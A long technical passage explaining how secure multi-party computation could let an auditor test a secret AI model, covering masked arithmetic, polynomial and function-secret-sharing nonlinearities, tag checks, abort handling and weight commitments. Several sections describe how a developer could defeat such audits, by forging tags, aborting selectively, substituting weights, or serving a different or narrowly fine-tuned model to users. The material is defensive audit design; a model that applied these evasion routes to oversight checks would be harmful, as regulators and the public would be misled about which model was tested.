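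The result can be too high by one in the last digit. For example, if the product and the mask are both 1,000, the masked value is 2,000. Dividing by 16 and rounding down gives 125 for the masked value and 62 for the mask, so the parties get 125 − 62 = 63, when the correct result is 62. With 12 binary digits after the point, this error is 1/4,096, which seldom matters. A much larger error occurs if the product plus the mask exceeds the modulus and wraps round before the division. The parties keep this rare by choosing a modulus far larger than the numbers they expect.

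Most of a network's multiplications occur in matrix products, and the rule works for these too, with matrices in place of single numbers. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others performs about 16.8 million multiplications, but the parties can add up each output from their shares before opening anything, so they open and truncate only 4,096 numbers. Convolutions, the sliding filters used in image networks, work the same way.

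The helper must multiply the matrix of weight masks by fresh input masks for every token the model processes. In an audit of a language model, it would therefore need computing power comparable to what running the model normally takes. The helper sends only the 4,096 results, as shares with their tags.

Pentyala and colleagues work with public weights, so the parties can compute such a layer without exchanging messages. Their method can also handle secret weights, but this takes more communication.

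### Replacing ReLU with a polynomial

Between its matrix products, a network applies nonlinear functions. Without them, several layers would reduce to a single matrix product. The simplest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative numbers into zero. To compute it, the parties have to find out whether a hidden number is negative, and neither can tell from its own share. Pentyala and colleagues give an example in which numbers wrap around at 256 and one party holds 201. The secret is 5 if the other party holds 60, but −5 if it holds 50.

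Asterisk's comparison method takes 16 rounds of messages for 64-digit binary numbers. The polynomial that Wang and colleagues use instead needs only addition and multiplication:

P(x) = −0.001220703125x⁴ + 0.1181640625x² + 0.5x + 0.40625

They fitted it to ReLU for inputs between −7 and 7. Some values show how well it does:

| Input | ReLU | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
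| 3 | 3 | 2.87 |
| 7 | 7 | 6.77 |
| 20 | 20 | −137.64 |

The polynomial is a rough fit around zero and useless far outside the interval. The developer therefore has to retrain the model to work with the polynomial and keep its inputs in range, so the audited model differs slightly from the original.

Computing this polynomial one multiplication at a time would take eight rounds, two for each degree. Arranging the multiplications as a tree would reduce this to four. Wang and colleagues compute it in two, whatever the degree, because the helper prepares powers of a random number in advance.

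The helper picks a random *r* for each input and deals out shares of *r*, *r*², *r*³ and *r*⁴. It also sends both parties the sum λ_x + r, which hides both numbers. When the masked input x + λ_x arrives, the parties subtract this sum from it and get c = x − r. They both know *c*, but it tells them nothing about *x* because *r* is random and unknown to them. Since x = c + r, its square is

x² = c² + 2cr + r²

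Everything on the right is either public or held as shares, and the only multiplications are by public numbers, so each party can compute its share of *x*² without sending a message. For example, if *x* is 5 and *r* is 12, then *c* is −7, and 49 − 168 + 144 gives 25. The parties build up the higher powers in the same way, combine them using the polynomial's coefficients, and use the two rounds to open one masked result.

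With a higher degree, the helper still has to send more numbers and the parties do more local arithmetic. The helper sends 2k + 4 numbers to prepare a polynomial of degree *k*, or 12 for degree 4. The first version of the paper used a different two-party method that took four rounds. It also used a degree-6 polynomial on the narrower interval from −5 to 5, with an average squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.016 for the current polynomial.

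Truncation is harder here than for a single multiplication. The parties let the fractional digits accumulate through all the powers and remove 48 of them at the end, so the numbers before truncation are very large and more likely to wrap round. Wang and colleagues put the chance of this at no more than 2⁻³⁷ per evaluation, or about one in 137 billion. Their calculation seems to leave out the 12 fractional digits that remain in the output. If these are included, the paper's definitions give about 2⁻²⁵ for an input of 7, or one in 40 million. Wang and colleagues saw no failures in 1,000 encrypted image classifications, but these involved only about 17 million evaluations, too few to tell which figure is right.

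This difference would matter in a large audit. If a language model had 32 layers that each applied the polynomial 11,000 times per token, writing 1,000 answers of 200 tokens would take about 70 billion evaluations. If a typical output were around 1, roughly 260 of those evaluations would fail. Each failure would replace a small number with one in the hundreds of millions, which would probably ruin the token. The tag check wouldn't catch these failures, because they don't involve tampering. Ten more binary digits would make failures a thousand times rarer, but the values and the tags' 40 digits already fill the 128-digit numbers that Wang and colleagues compute with.

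### Opening a masked input and using one-time keys

Function secret sharing computes ReLU exactly, so the developer does not need to retrain a ReLU network. It splits a function into two keys, one for each party, just as ordinary secret sharing splits a number. Each key alone reveals nothing about which function it came from. Both parties apply their keys to the same public input, and the results add up to the function's value.

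Function secret sharing requires a public input, but the input in an audit is secret. Boyle, Chandran and colleagues, in *Function Secret Sharing for Mixed-Mode and Fixed-Point Secure Computation*, trace the solution to a 2019 paper by Boyle and others. A dealer, who has much the same role as the helper, picks a mask and makes keys for a version of the function shifted by that mask. The parties reveal the masked input to each other and apply their keys to it, and the shift in the function cancels the mask.

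A small table can serve as a key. Let numbers wrap at 8, so that 0 to 3 are themselves and 4 to 7 stand for −4 to −1. The dealer picks the mask 3, writes down what ReLU should return for each possible masked input, and splits every entry into two shares:

| Masked input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output (only the dealer sees this) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
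| Developer's key | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Auditor's key | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

If the secret is 2, the parties open 2 + 3 = 5. Each party looks up entry 5 in its own table and finds a 5. The two entries add to 10, which wraps to 2, the correct output. If the secret is −2, they open −2 + 3 = 1, and their entries, 1 and 7, add to 8, which wraps to 0. They never see the mask or the row of correct outputs, and they hold the result only as shares. They must then throw the tables away, because each mask can safely hide only one value.

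A table for 64-digit binary numbers would need 2⁶⁴ entries, so real systems reduce the problem to a comparison with a secret threshold, which fits into a short key. Subtracting the mask from the masked input gives the secret's sign, and the only hard part is determining whether the lower digits have to borrow. In an example from Pentyala and colleagues, numbers wrap at 256 and the mask is 100. For a secret of −5, the parties open 95, which is less than 100, so the subtraction borrows and the secret is negative. For a secret of 5, they open 105 and the subtraction doesn't borrow. The parties use the keys to make this comparison without revealing the mask.

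Each comparison key describes a binary tree of pseudorandom numbers. The two parties' trees are identical except along the path to the secret threshold. Each party walks from the root towards the opened number, turning left or right according to that number's binary digits. Where this walk leaves the threshold's path, corrections built into the keys make the two outputs combine to 1 if the opened number is below the threshold and to 0 if it is above. After that, the parties' numbers are the same and cancel out. For 64-bit numbers, the walk takes 63 steps, and the parties exchange no messages during it.

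Once the parties have shares of the sign, they multiply the secret by 1 or 0 to complete the ReLU. The ReLU takes three rounds in Pentyala and colleagues' version: one to open the masked input, one to convert the sign into ordinary shares, and one to multiply.

Their version assumes that both servers follow the protocol, but in an audit, a party could change the result by adding an error to its output share. *SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) adapts function secret sharing to malicious parties. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARK as a system in which an outside dealer sends the parties authenticated keys and other correlated randomness. Authentication extends the tags' protection to the keys' outputs.

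*LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps this protection with smaller keys. It builds on Grotto, a semi-honest method whose comparison keys are half the usual size. Shark's creators had written that nobody knew how to make Grotto secure against malicious parties. *LightShark* does this, and it supports ReLU, truncation and splines (curves made of several polynomial pieces).

These systems depend on their dealer about as heavily as Asterisk depends on its helper, because the dealer knows the masks. The parties could generate the keys together instead, but Xue and colleagues note that this takes a secure computation with a round of messages for every level of the tree. Asterisk achieves fairness by having its helper hold back the output mask until the tag check has passed, which a dealer that only hands out material in advance cannot do.

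### What language models add

Current language models are transformers, which need more complicated functions than ReLU. In an attention layer, each token gathers information from other tokens. The model computes a score for each of them, then uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Other layers often use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

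Transformers also use layer normalisation to keep their numbers in a stable range across dozens of layers. It subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The image networks that Wang and colleagues tested use batch normalisation, whose averages and standard deviations are fixed once training ends. The parties can therefore multiply by and add constants that the developer knows. In a transformer, the average and standard deviation depend on the secret input, so the parties have to compute a square root and a division on hidden numbers.

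A single low-degree polynomial approximates these functions poorly. The reciprocal of a number, for example, grows without limit as the number approaches zero, and exponentials cover an enormous range. Ma and colleagues divide the input range into intervals and use a different simple polynomial on each. The parties open the masked input and use one-time keys to get shares of the coefficients for the correct interval, without learning which interval it is. They then evaluate the polynomial on shares. The result is approximate but can be close, and the same procedure works for GELU, exponentials, reciprocals and inverse square roots. Ma and colleagues assume that the parties follow the protocol, and they usually treat the model as public, so an audit would need the authenticated keys of a system like Shark.

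Softmax also requires comparisons, because implementations usually subtract the largest score before taking exponentials to prevent overflow. The parties can find the largest score by comparing scores in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. If each comparison takes three rounds, finding the largest of 1,000 scores takes 10 stages, or 30 rounds. Choosing the most likely of 100,000 possible next tokens takes 17 stages, or 51 rounds. The parties can run all the comparisons within a stage at the same time and process many questions in parallel, but they have to finish each token of an answer before starting the next.

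A model normally looks up each token of a question in a table of number lists, called embeddings, but in an audit the developer must not see which row the auditor needs. Pentyala and colleagues solve the same problem for the characters of a drug's formula by writing each one as a row of zeros with a single 1 and multiplying that row by the table, which gives the correct list of numbers. Their alphabet has only 65 symbols, whereas with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the auditor would enter 100,000 hidden numbers for each token. Because the table is secret too, the parties would have to use the full multiplication rule.

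Wang and colleagues leave transformers to future work, while Zeng and colleagues have already run LightShark on BERT and GPT models. Function secret sharing is therefore more developed for auditing language models. It may also be possible to add it to the helper's protocol, because the helper already knows the mask on every circulating value, which is what a dealer needs to make a one-time key. The helper could supply authenticated keys for softmax, GELU and normalisation, and still release the output mask at the end. Wang and colleagues do not try this, and the combination would need a security proof.

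## Detecting tampering and reading a failed check

In the multiplication example, the developer adds the two shares of the masked product and tells the auditor that the total is 85. If it announced 88 instead, the auditor would continue with a hidden product of 38 rather than 35. Enough such changes could turn a bad score into a good one. Tags let the auditor detect them before either side learns the score.

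### Tags and the tag check

A tag is a value multiplied by a secret key. For a value *x* and a key α, the tag is *t* = α*x*. The developer and the auditor each hold a share of α, so neither knows it. (The helper does know it, and the tags would be worthless if it told the developer.)

Suppose α is 17. Modulo 101, the tag of 85 is 85 × 17 = 1,445, which wraps to 31. The parties can't do this multiplication directly, so they build the tag from the tags of the masks, which the helper deals out as shares:

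| Number | Value | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Weight's mask | 20 | 37 |
| Input's mask | 33 | 56 |
| Product of those masks | 54 | 9 |
| Output mask | 50 | 42 |

They then apply the multiplication rule again, with every term multiplied by α:

27 × 38 × 17 − 27 × 56 − 38 × 37 + 9 + 42 = 14,575, which wraps to 31

The parties hold the 17 and the four tags only as shares, so each party computes its share of the 31 without exchanging messages.

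Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *CompactTag*, set out the tag check step by step. Each party takes its share of the tag and subtracts the announced value times its share of the key. If the announced value is correct, the two results add up to 31 − 85 × 17, which wraps to 0. Say the developer's shares are 60 of the key and 90 of the tag, and the auditor's are 58 and 42:

| Announced value | Developer's result | Auditor's result | Sum |
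|---|---|---|---|
| 85 (correct) | 40 | 61 | 0 |
| 88 (false) | 62 | 89 | 50 |

The false value is 3 too high, so its tag should be 3 × 17 = 51 higher. The developer could pass the check by adding 51 to its result and sending 12 instead of 62. But it doesn't know α, and because 101 is prime, each of the 101 possible keys requires a different adjustment, so a guess has a 1 in 101 chance of passing.

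If the auditor sent its 89 first, the developer could reply with 12, the number that brings the sum to 0. Both parties therefore commit to their results before either reveals one. A party can do this by combining its result with a long random number and publishing a hash, or short fingerprint, of the two.

A failed check reveals the key to the developer. The developer knows that it added 3 and that the sum came to 50, and 17 is the only key that fits. It could then forge any tag, so the parties must not continue with the same key. In Xue and colleagues' hardware-based system, a single failure makes all of the session's random material unusable.

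### Checking many values at once

An audit may open billions of masked values, and checking each one separately would be slow. In *New Primitives for Actively-Secure MPC over Rings*, Damgård, Escudero and colleagues note that parties can postpone the checks and do many together. Checking only the sum of the values would not be safe, because a developer could add 3 to one value and subtract 3 from another without changing the sum.

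Instead, the parties multiply each value by its own random coefficient and check the sum. With coefficients of 12 and 70, the two changes become 3 × 12 − 3 × 70 = −174, which wraps to 28, so they no longer cancel. They would cancel only if the two coefficients were equal, a 1 in 101 chance. The developer could also guess the key, so its total chance of success is just under 2 in 101. Each party commits to only one number, however many values they check.

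The parties have to draw the coefficients after they have opened all the values, because a developer that knew the coefficients in advance could choose changes that cancel out. Xue and colleagues guard against this by having protected modules freeze the data each side submitted before generating any coefficients.

Real systems use much larger numbers than 101. Xue and colleagues calculate modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 and give every value three tags under three independent keys, each with its own set of coefficients. A cheat has to get past all three checks. They put the chance that any forgery succeeds in up to four billion batches at about 2⁻¹⁴⁸, which is negligible. Sharing one set of coefficients would undo this protection, because changes that cancelled in one check would cancel in all three.

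Tags also take computing time. When Wang, Sarkar and colleagues measured SPDZ2k, a protocol that uses similar tags, on image networks and a transformer, calculating tags took about 30 percent of the online time. In SPDZ2k, a matrix product needs roughly as many multiplications for its tags as for its values. CompactTag computes the tags with a shortcut and then verifies a compressed version of them. For a layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others for each of 200 tokens, the paper's formulas imply about 18 million tag multiplications instead of 3.4 billion. The measured gains were smaller, with tag calculation up to 23 times faster and the online phase up to 1.47 times faster.

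### Why ordinary computer arithmetic weakens tags

The argument that each key requires a different adjustment depends on the modulus being prime. Wang and colleagues use a power of two instead, for speed. Damgård and colleagues found that a power-of-two modulus made multiplications, equality tests and comparisons four to six times faster than in SPDZ, which uses a prime.

Suppose numbers wrap around at 256 and the developer adds 128 to a value. The tag should then change by 128α, where α is the key. If α is 6, the change is 768, which is three times 256, so it wraps to 0 and the old tag is still correct. The same happens for every even α, so the developer can leave the tag alone and escape detection half the time. In general, with arithmetic modulo 2^*l*, adding 2^(*l*−1) goes undetected whenever α is even.

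This change could also help a developer cheat, because it flips the sign of the hidden number. A hidden 5 becomes 133, which stands for −123. If the audit function subtracts the pass mark from the score and releases only the sign of the result, a developer that expects to fail could use this change to get a one-in-two chance of passing.

Other changes are easier to catch. If the developer adds 64, the correct adjustment depends on the last two binary digits of the key, so a guess works one time in four. If it adds 1, the adjustment depends on all eight digits, and a guess works one time in 256.

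In *SPDZ2k*, Cramer, Damgård and colleagues (2018) repaired the tags by calculating with more digits than the values need. The values keep their *l* binary digits, but the parties compute shares and tags modulo 2^(*l*+*s*) and pick a key with *s* digits. With eight extra digits, numbers wrap round at 65,536 instead of 256, and the key lies between 0 and 255. Adding 128 now requires a tag adjustment of 128α, which differs for each of the 256 possible keys. The developer can still add 32,768 without detection whenever α is even, but this change disappears when the parties discard the extra digits, because 32,768 is a multiple of 256.

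The proof uses the same idea. Any change that affects the digits that count can be divided by two until it is odd. Every odd number has an inverse modulo a power of two, so a developer that adjusted the tag correctly could use that inverse to work out the whole key. Its chance of success is therefore at most 2^(−*s*), the chance of guessing *s* random binary digits.

Batch checks are slightly weaker because the random coefficients can combine several changes into one that is divisible by a higher power of two. Each further factor of two makes the key twice as easy to guess but is only half as likely to occur. With 40 extra digits, there are 40 such cases, each adding at most 2⁻⁴¹ to the developer's chance of escaping detection. Together with the original 2⁻⁴⁰, this limits the chance to about one in 52 billion. Cramer and colleagues improved on a cruder analysis that would have given a limit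 of only one in a million.

Wang and colleagues adapt this repair to the helper's protocol and show that a forgery passes the check with probability at most 2^(−*s*+⌈log₂(*s*+1)⌉), where *s* is the number of extra digits and the brackets mean rounding up. They use 40 extra digits, which gives a bound of 2⁻³⁴, or about one in 17 billion. A developer would need more than 170 million attempts to have a 1 percent chance of getting one forgery past the check, and almost all those attempts would end in a failed check.

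The first version of their paper defined the values, key and tags all modulo 2^*l*, with no extra digits, so it seems to have had the even-key weakness. Like the reused mask, this flaw would not have shown up in ordinary tests.

### Holding back the score

As in Asterisk, the helper in Wang and colleagues' protocol holds back the output mask until the tag check passes. In the example, both parties would have the 85 but would need the helper's mask, 50, to learn the result. If the check fails, neither party learns anything.

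The helper shouldn't rely on the developer's claim that the check passed. In one simple arrangement, both parties would send their results from the check to the helper, which would add them. They would first disguise the results by adding a random number to one and subtracting it from the other. The sum would stay the same, but the helper, which knows all the masks, could learn nothing from the separate numbers.

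A developer can stop the run at any point before it knows the score, either by disconnecting or by sending nonsense. So fairness doesn't guarantee that the audit will produce a result. Wang and colleagues leave that stronger property, called guaranteed output delivery, to future work.

Most protocols for a dishonest majority do not guarantee fairness and provide only "security with abort", as Baum, Orsini and colleagues call it in *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability*. Xue and colleagues' system is one of these, and they state that it does not prevent selective aborts.

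Selective aborts can badly distort the results of a series of audits. Suppose 80 of 100 audited models would pass and 20 would fail. If developers see each result first and abort whenever it is bad, the public record shows 80 passes, no fails and 20 technical problems. If they have to decide before seeing the results and abort 20 runs at random, the record shows about 64 passes and 16 fails, so the pass rate among completed audits is still about 80 percent.

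Repeat runs make this worse. Suppose that a developer can see the score, abort, blame the network and try again with new questions. The table shows its chance of ending up with a pass:

| Chance of passing one honest run | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 49% | 67% |
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 10% |

The effect is greatest for models near the pass mark, where an honest result matters most. With fairness, the chance stays at the value in the first column no matter how many runs the developer aborts, because the developer can't tell which ones to abort.

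A developer may still have a good idea of the score from its own tests and could abort because it expects to fail. Fairness can't prevent this, but if the auditor publishes every aborted run, others can at least see how often runs abort.

### What a failed check shows

A failed check shows that some number in the computation did not match its tag. The developer may have changed a value, but the auditor could have caused the same failure by sending a false share or result during the check. A software bug or memory error could also have corrupted a share by accident. If one party's counter for the shared random numbers skipped a step, its later shares would be wrong too.

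Network delays can also cause failures. Karmakar and colleagues warn that if a protocol is designed for a network where every message arrives within a known time, delays alone can stop it from finishing or even break its security. A timeout is therefore much weaker evidence of cheating than a tag that does not match.

With only two parties, an honest auditor knows that it followed the protocol, so it can conclude from a failed check that the fault was on the developer's side, provided its own equipment worked and the helper did its job. But it can't prove this to an outsider, because the developer can make the same accusation against the auditor, and the sum of 50 is consistent with both accusations.

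Showing the helper all the messages to settle the dispute would expose the secrets that the audit was meant to protect. The helper knows every mask and share, so it could recalculate what each party should have sent, but it could also remove the masks from the values in the messages.

Cryptographers have designed protocols that identify a cheat without doing this. *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, 2015) began the systematic study of protocols in which an abort always reveals at least one malicious party. The paper's protocol gets its correlated randomness from a trusted setup. A helper provides something similar, so it may be possible to add this guarantee to a helper-assisted audit. Wang and colleagues prove fairness for their protocol but do not claim that it identifies cheats.

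Cohen, Doerner and colleagues write in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release* that known protocols for identifying a cheater rely on heavy tools such as general zero-knowledge proofs, and are substantially less efficient than protocols that merely abort. Baum, Orsini and colleagues reduced this overhead by having the parties commit to certain secret values in advance and open some of the commitments after a failure. They expect these commitments to add two to three times the communication of one main step in preparing the computation.

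Identifying a cheater usually helps the honest parties agree whom to exclude before they start again. This is of little use in a two-party audit, which needs both parties. Letting an outsider see who cheated would be more useful, and Baum, Orsini and colleagues also make this possible by having the parties post data to a public bulletin board. They mention combining identification with a distributed ledger to impose financial penalties for cheating. In an audit, both sides could pay a deposit and lose it if the posted data showed that they had cheated.

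A passed check means that nobody tampered with the computation, barring a tiny chance of forgery. The developer could still have entered the wrong model's weights.

### Proposed rules for repeat runs

A failed check can have innocent causes, so auditors need a way to repeat it. The cryptographic papers specify when to abort but not how an auditor should treat a second attempt. The following rules are proposals, not established practice.

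1. **Agree on the number of attempts before the first run.** Three might be reasonable. If bad luck ruins 5 percent of runs independently, it ruins two in a row about once in 400 audits, and three in a row once in 8,000.
2. **Publish every attempt.** The auditor's report should list each run that started, when and how it ended, and whether the cause was a timeout or a mismatched tag.
3. **Keep the same weights and the same questions.** Both parties should commit to them before the first run. If the model's answers involve random choices, the parties should fix those too. A repeat then gives the same score apart from small rounding differences, so the developer gains nothing by aborting, even in a protocol without fairness.
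4. **Replace all the random material.** A failed check may have revealed the key, and the parties must not reuse masks.
5. **Rehearse after a failure.** The parties should run the same software with public weights and public questions. Nothing in a rehearsal is secret, so they and the helper can compare every message and find a bug or a network fault.
6. **Report repeated failure as "not completed".** It should count as neither a pass nor a fail. If a law or a promise requires a pass before launch, the developer has not yet met it.

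The third rule has a drawback if the questions are faulty, for example because the auditor misformatted some of them. In that case, the auditor should explain publicly why it is replacing them and commit to the new set.

The last rule doesn't establish who was responsible, because a hostile auditor could cause failures to embarrass a developer. Repeated failures involving one developer across several auditors would be stronger evidence against that developer than any single case. If a developer had 6 failures in 20 runs when the normal rate was 5 percent, the probability of at least that many by chance would be about 1 in 3,000, though the cause might still be bad software.

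### Convincing people who did not take part

After a successful audit, the auditor can trust the tag because the developer didn't know the key during the run, but the tag can't prove the result to a regulator who wasn't there. The auditor could reveal that the key was 17 and show that the value 85 has the correct tag, 31, but anyone who knows the key can also write down 86 and its correct tag, 48. The developer and the auditor could have made up the whole record together.

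The simplest remedy is for both parties to digitally sign the result, a description of the function, and the commitments to their inputs. The helper could also sign a statement that the check passed. Neither party could then deny the result or change it later. A regulator would still have to believe that the developer and the auditor had not colluded, which is harder if the developer chose the auditor and pays its fees. The helper's signature wouldn't rule out collusion, because the two parties could pool their shares to learn α and make a false result pass the check.

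A regulator could also take part in the computation as a third party, with its own shares of the values and the key. The protocol works for more than two parties, and security holds as long as one of them is honest, so the regulator would need to trust only itself and the helper. This wouldn't help the public, who can't all take part.

*Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) extends SPDZ so that anyone with the record of the protocol can check that the output is correct, even if all the parties that ran it were corrupt. The online phase takes about twice as much work as in ordinary SPDZ. Schoenmakers and Veeningen introduced the same idea independently, according to Baum, Orsini and colleagues.

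In this literature, "auditor" means anyone who checks the computation afterwards, so "verifier" is clearer here. The 2023 survey *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* gives a definition in which the verifier receives the system's public parameters, commitments to the inputs, the output and a proof. The verifier runs a public procedure on these, which accepts if the output is what the function gives for the committed inputs. The procedure needs no secret key, so a regulator, a journalist or a rival company could run it.

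In the 2014 protocol, the verifier has to go through the entire record, which would be enormous for a language model. Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup*, replace the record with a short proof that the computing parties produce jointly. They describe the benefit as graceful degradation. If more parties are corrupt than an ordinary protocol can tolerate, an auditable protocol loses secrecy but still prevents a false result from passing, whereas an ordinary one loses both secrecy and correctness.

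In a test with 32 servers, the system took about 678 seconds to produce a proof for a computation with just over a million constraints. Constraints are the basic equations of such a proof, and each covers about one multiplication. The proof was about 1.5 kilobytes long and took less than 40 milliseconds to check. In a smaller test, an auction with 125 bidders, the proof added about 10 percent to the running time.

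A language model with a billion weights performs roughly a thousand times as many multiplications for a single token as that larger test did. At the same rate, the proof for one token would take nearly eight days. The test used a general-purpose proof system from 2021, and a system designed for the large matrix products in neural networks should be faster. The 2021 system also depends on a one-time trusted setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs.

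For most audits, signatures are probably enough. Readers of a company's accounts also rely on an auditor's signature and can't recheck the books themselves. A public proof is worth producing mainly when people have reason to suspect that the developer and the auditor are working together. Even then, the proof covers only the computation, so they could still agree beforehand to use easy questions or a substitute model.

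## Making sure the audited model is the deployed one

The tag check can't show whether the developer entered the weights of the deployed model. A developer worried about a cyberattack test could enter an older, weaker model, or a version trained to refuse almost everything, and the protocol would compute an accurate score for that model instead.

Submitting different weights from the deployed model's, known as input substitution, doesn't count as cheating in security proofs, because the ideal function accepts any weights. Xue and colleagues list ten ways to attack a system like theirs and design defences against eight. Input substitution is one of the other two, and they mark it "allowed by the functionality". They add that a public hash of the model's architecture doesn't authenticate its weights. A safe model and a dangerous one can have the same architecture, and therefore the same hash.

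To close this gap, the developer has to commit to its weights, the parties have to check that the weights entered into the audit match the commitment, and someone has to show that the live service uses those same weights.

### Committing to the weights

The developer's commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, must cover exact bytes, because developers can store the same model in several number formats. Xue and colleagues specify that it covers the rounded weights used in the computation, in a fixed order. They also require the client or an independent authority to authorise the commitment, since a developer acting alone could commit to a better-behaved model than the one it deploys. In some earlier schemes for certifying fairness, a regulator signs a hash of the model, but a regulator that has never tested the model can confirm little more than the date of the commitment.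 That date is still useful, because a developer that commits before an audit is announced can't tailor the weights to the audit.

### Checking the entered weights with Arc

Recomputing the commitment inside the secure computation would check the weights, but this is slow because ordinary hash functions consist of long chains of nonlinear steps. *SecDVA* (2026) describes a system for valuing private datasets before a sale. The same problem arises there because a seller has to show that its hidden data match a public commitment, and standard commitments use either hash functions or exponentiation, both of which are slow in MPC.

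*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more efficient check. Its system, Arc, treats the list of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and checks whether the committed and entered polynomials have the same value at one random point. Two different polynomials have the same value at only a small fraction of the possible points, so they almost always differ at a random one.

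For example, if a model's weights are 7, 9 and 4, the polynomial is g(B) = 7B + 9B² + 4B³, with all arithmetic done modulo 101.

1. The developer publishes a polynomial commitment to g. This is a short value, however many weights there are, and it lets the developer prove later what g equals at any chosen point without revealing g.
2. At the start of the audit, the developer enters the weights as shares. It also enters a random mask, say 40, and commits to that too.
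3. The parties jointly draw a random point, say 10.
4. They compute 40 + 7 × 10 + 9 × 100 + 4 × 1,000 = 5,010 on their shares. They open the result, which wraps to 61.
5. The developer proves that the committed polynomial at 10, plus the committed mask, equals 61. The auditor checks the proof outside the secure computation.

If the developer entered 5 instead of 4 as the last weight, the parties would open 51. The developer would then have to prove that the committed numbers give 51, which the commitment scheme prevents because they give 61. The mask hides the unmasked result, 21, which would give the auditor an equation involving the secret weights.

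Step 4 needs little communication because the powers of 10 are public, so the parties exchange messages only to open the result. False weights pass if the two polynomials agree at the random point. With three weights, they can agree at no more than three points, so the chance is at most 3 in 101. Arc uses a prime with about 250 binary digits, which makes the chance negligible even for a trillion weights. Like Kanjalkar and colleagues' proof system, Arc depends on a one-time trusted setup.

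Lycklama and colleagues compared Arc with a standard hash and with Pedersen commitments, which commit to every number separately. The table shows how much time each method added to secure training. The parties were semi-honest and used a fast local network. Some of the longer times were extrapolated.

| Model | Training alone | Arc adds | Hash adds | Pedersen adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, 3.9 million weights | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
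| BERT language model, 85 million weights | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

Arc's checks take between a few seconds and a few minutes, at least ten times as long as a single prediction. An audit could spread this time over all its questions by checking the weights once and reusing the same shares.

Converting shares from arithmetic modulo a power of two to arithmetic modulo a prime takes between 35 and 66 percent of the added time for a prediction. With protection against malicious parties, the conversion took 25 seconds for the image network's 3.9 million weights, and the time grows in proportion to the number of weights. At that rate, a billion weights would take nearly two hours and 70 billion would take about five days. Wang and colleagues' protocol also uses arithmetic modulo a power of two, so it would need a similar conversion.

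All these measurements come from protocols with three computing parties. Lycklama and colleagues expect two-party protocols to be slower, and nobody appears to have run Arc's check with a helper. A helper might speed up the conversion because it has all the masks, but this would need a new protocol and a new proof.

If the underlying protocol can identify cheats, a mismatch also shows that the developer is at fault, because only the developer could have entered the wrong weights. To save time, Lycklama and colleagues first run a faster protocol that aborts without identifying the cheat. Only if that run fails do they switch to a slower protocol that can identify the cheat. The commitments ensure that both runs use the same inputs.

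Arc's own audits start from an answer that a user has received. Each answer comes with a 720-byte receipt containing signatures and commitments to the training data, the model, the question and the answer. The user can later request an audit of that answer, for instance to find out which features of the question influenced it, and the model's owner must then enter the weights that match the commitment in the receipt. This ties the audit to the live service. But the service must either produce its answers by secure computation or attach a proof to each one, and neither is practical for a large commercial chatbot.

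### Tying the commitment to the live service

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, give a formal definition of an honest service. Let M*(x) be the distribution of answers that the agreed model gives to a request *x*, and S(x) the distribution that the service actually gives. The service has integrity if

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε for every request *x*

where D is an agreed measure of distance and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. (The full definition also covers billing.)

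Many services fail to meet this standard. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit by Gao and others, which tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's open Llama models. Answers from 11 of the endpoints differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. Companies often compress models to save money, so the differences don't necessarily indicate fraud. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that a provider's routine operations can break the link between an evaluation and a live model, even when the provider believes it is still serving the same model.

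The simplest check is to compare live answers with reference answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes replaying a service's answers on a trusted copy of the model, and notes that random spot checks can cover the whole service because systematic faults show up in any sample. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes asking everyday questions repeatedly and comparing how often each one-token answer comes up. Both methods need the model's weights or reference answers generated with them, and an auditor of a secret model starts with neither.

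The audit itself could produce the reference answers, though this is a proposal rather than an established method. While the committed weights are in the computation, the parties could run 300 extra secret questions and reveal the first token of each answer to the auditor alone. That would expose about 5,000 bits. The auditor would later send the same questions to the live service, mixed with ordinary requests, from accounts the developer can't recognise. If the live model chose a different first token 2 percent of the time, the auditor would expect six differences. Rounding in the secure computation also changes some tokens, so the auditor would first have to measure the normal rate of these changes on an open model.

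Such comparisons detect crude swaps better than subtle ones. *Referential Security* cites a finding by Cai and others that software-only checks are unreliable when the substitute is close to the original. A developer could also fine-tune a model to behave differently only on requests about weapons, and the altered model would pass any comparison based on other topics.

The provider might also recognise the checks and answer them with the advertised model while serving users a different one. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out this weakness in an earlier scheme. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a trusted auditor who keeps the verification material secret and uses only the reasoning summaries that ordinary users see.

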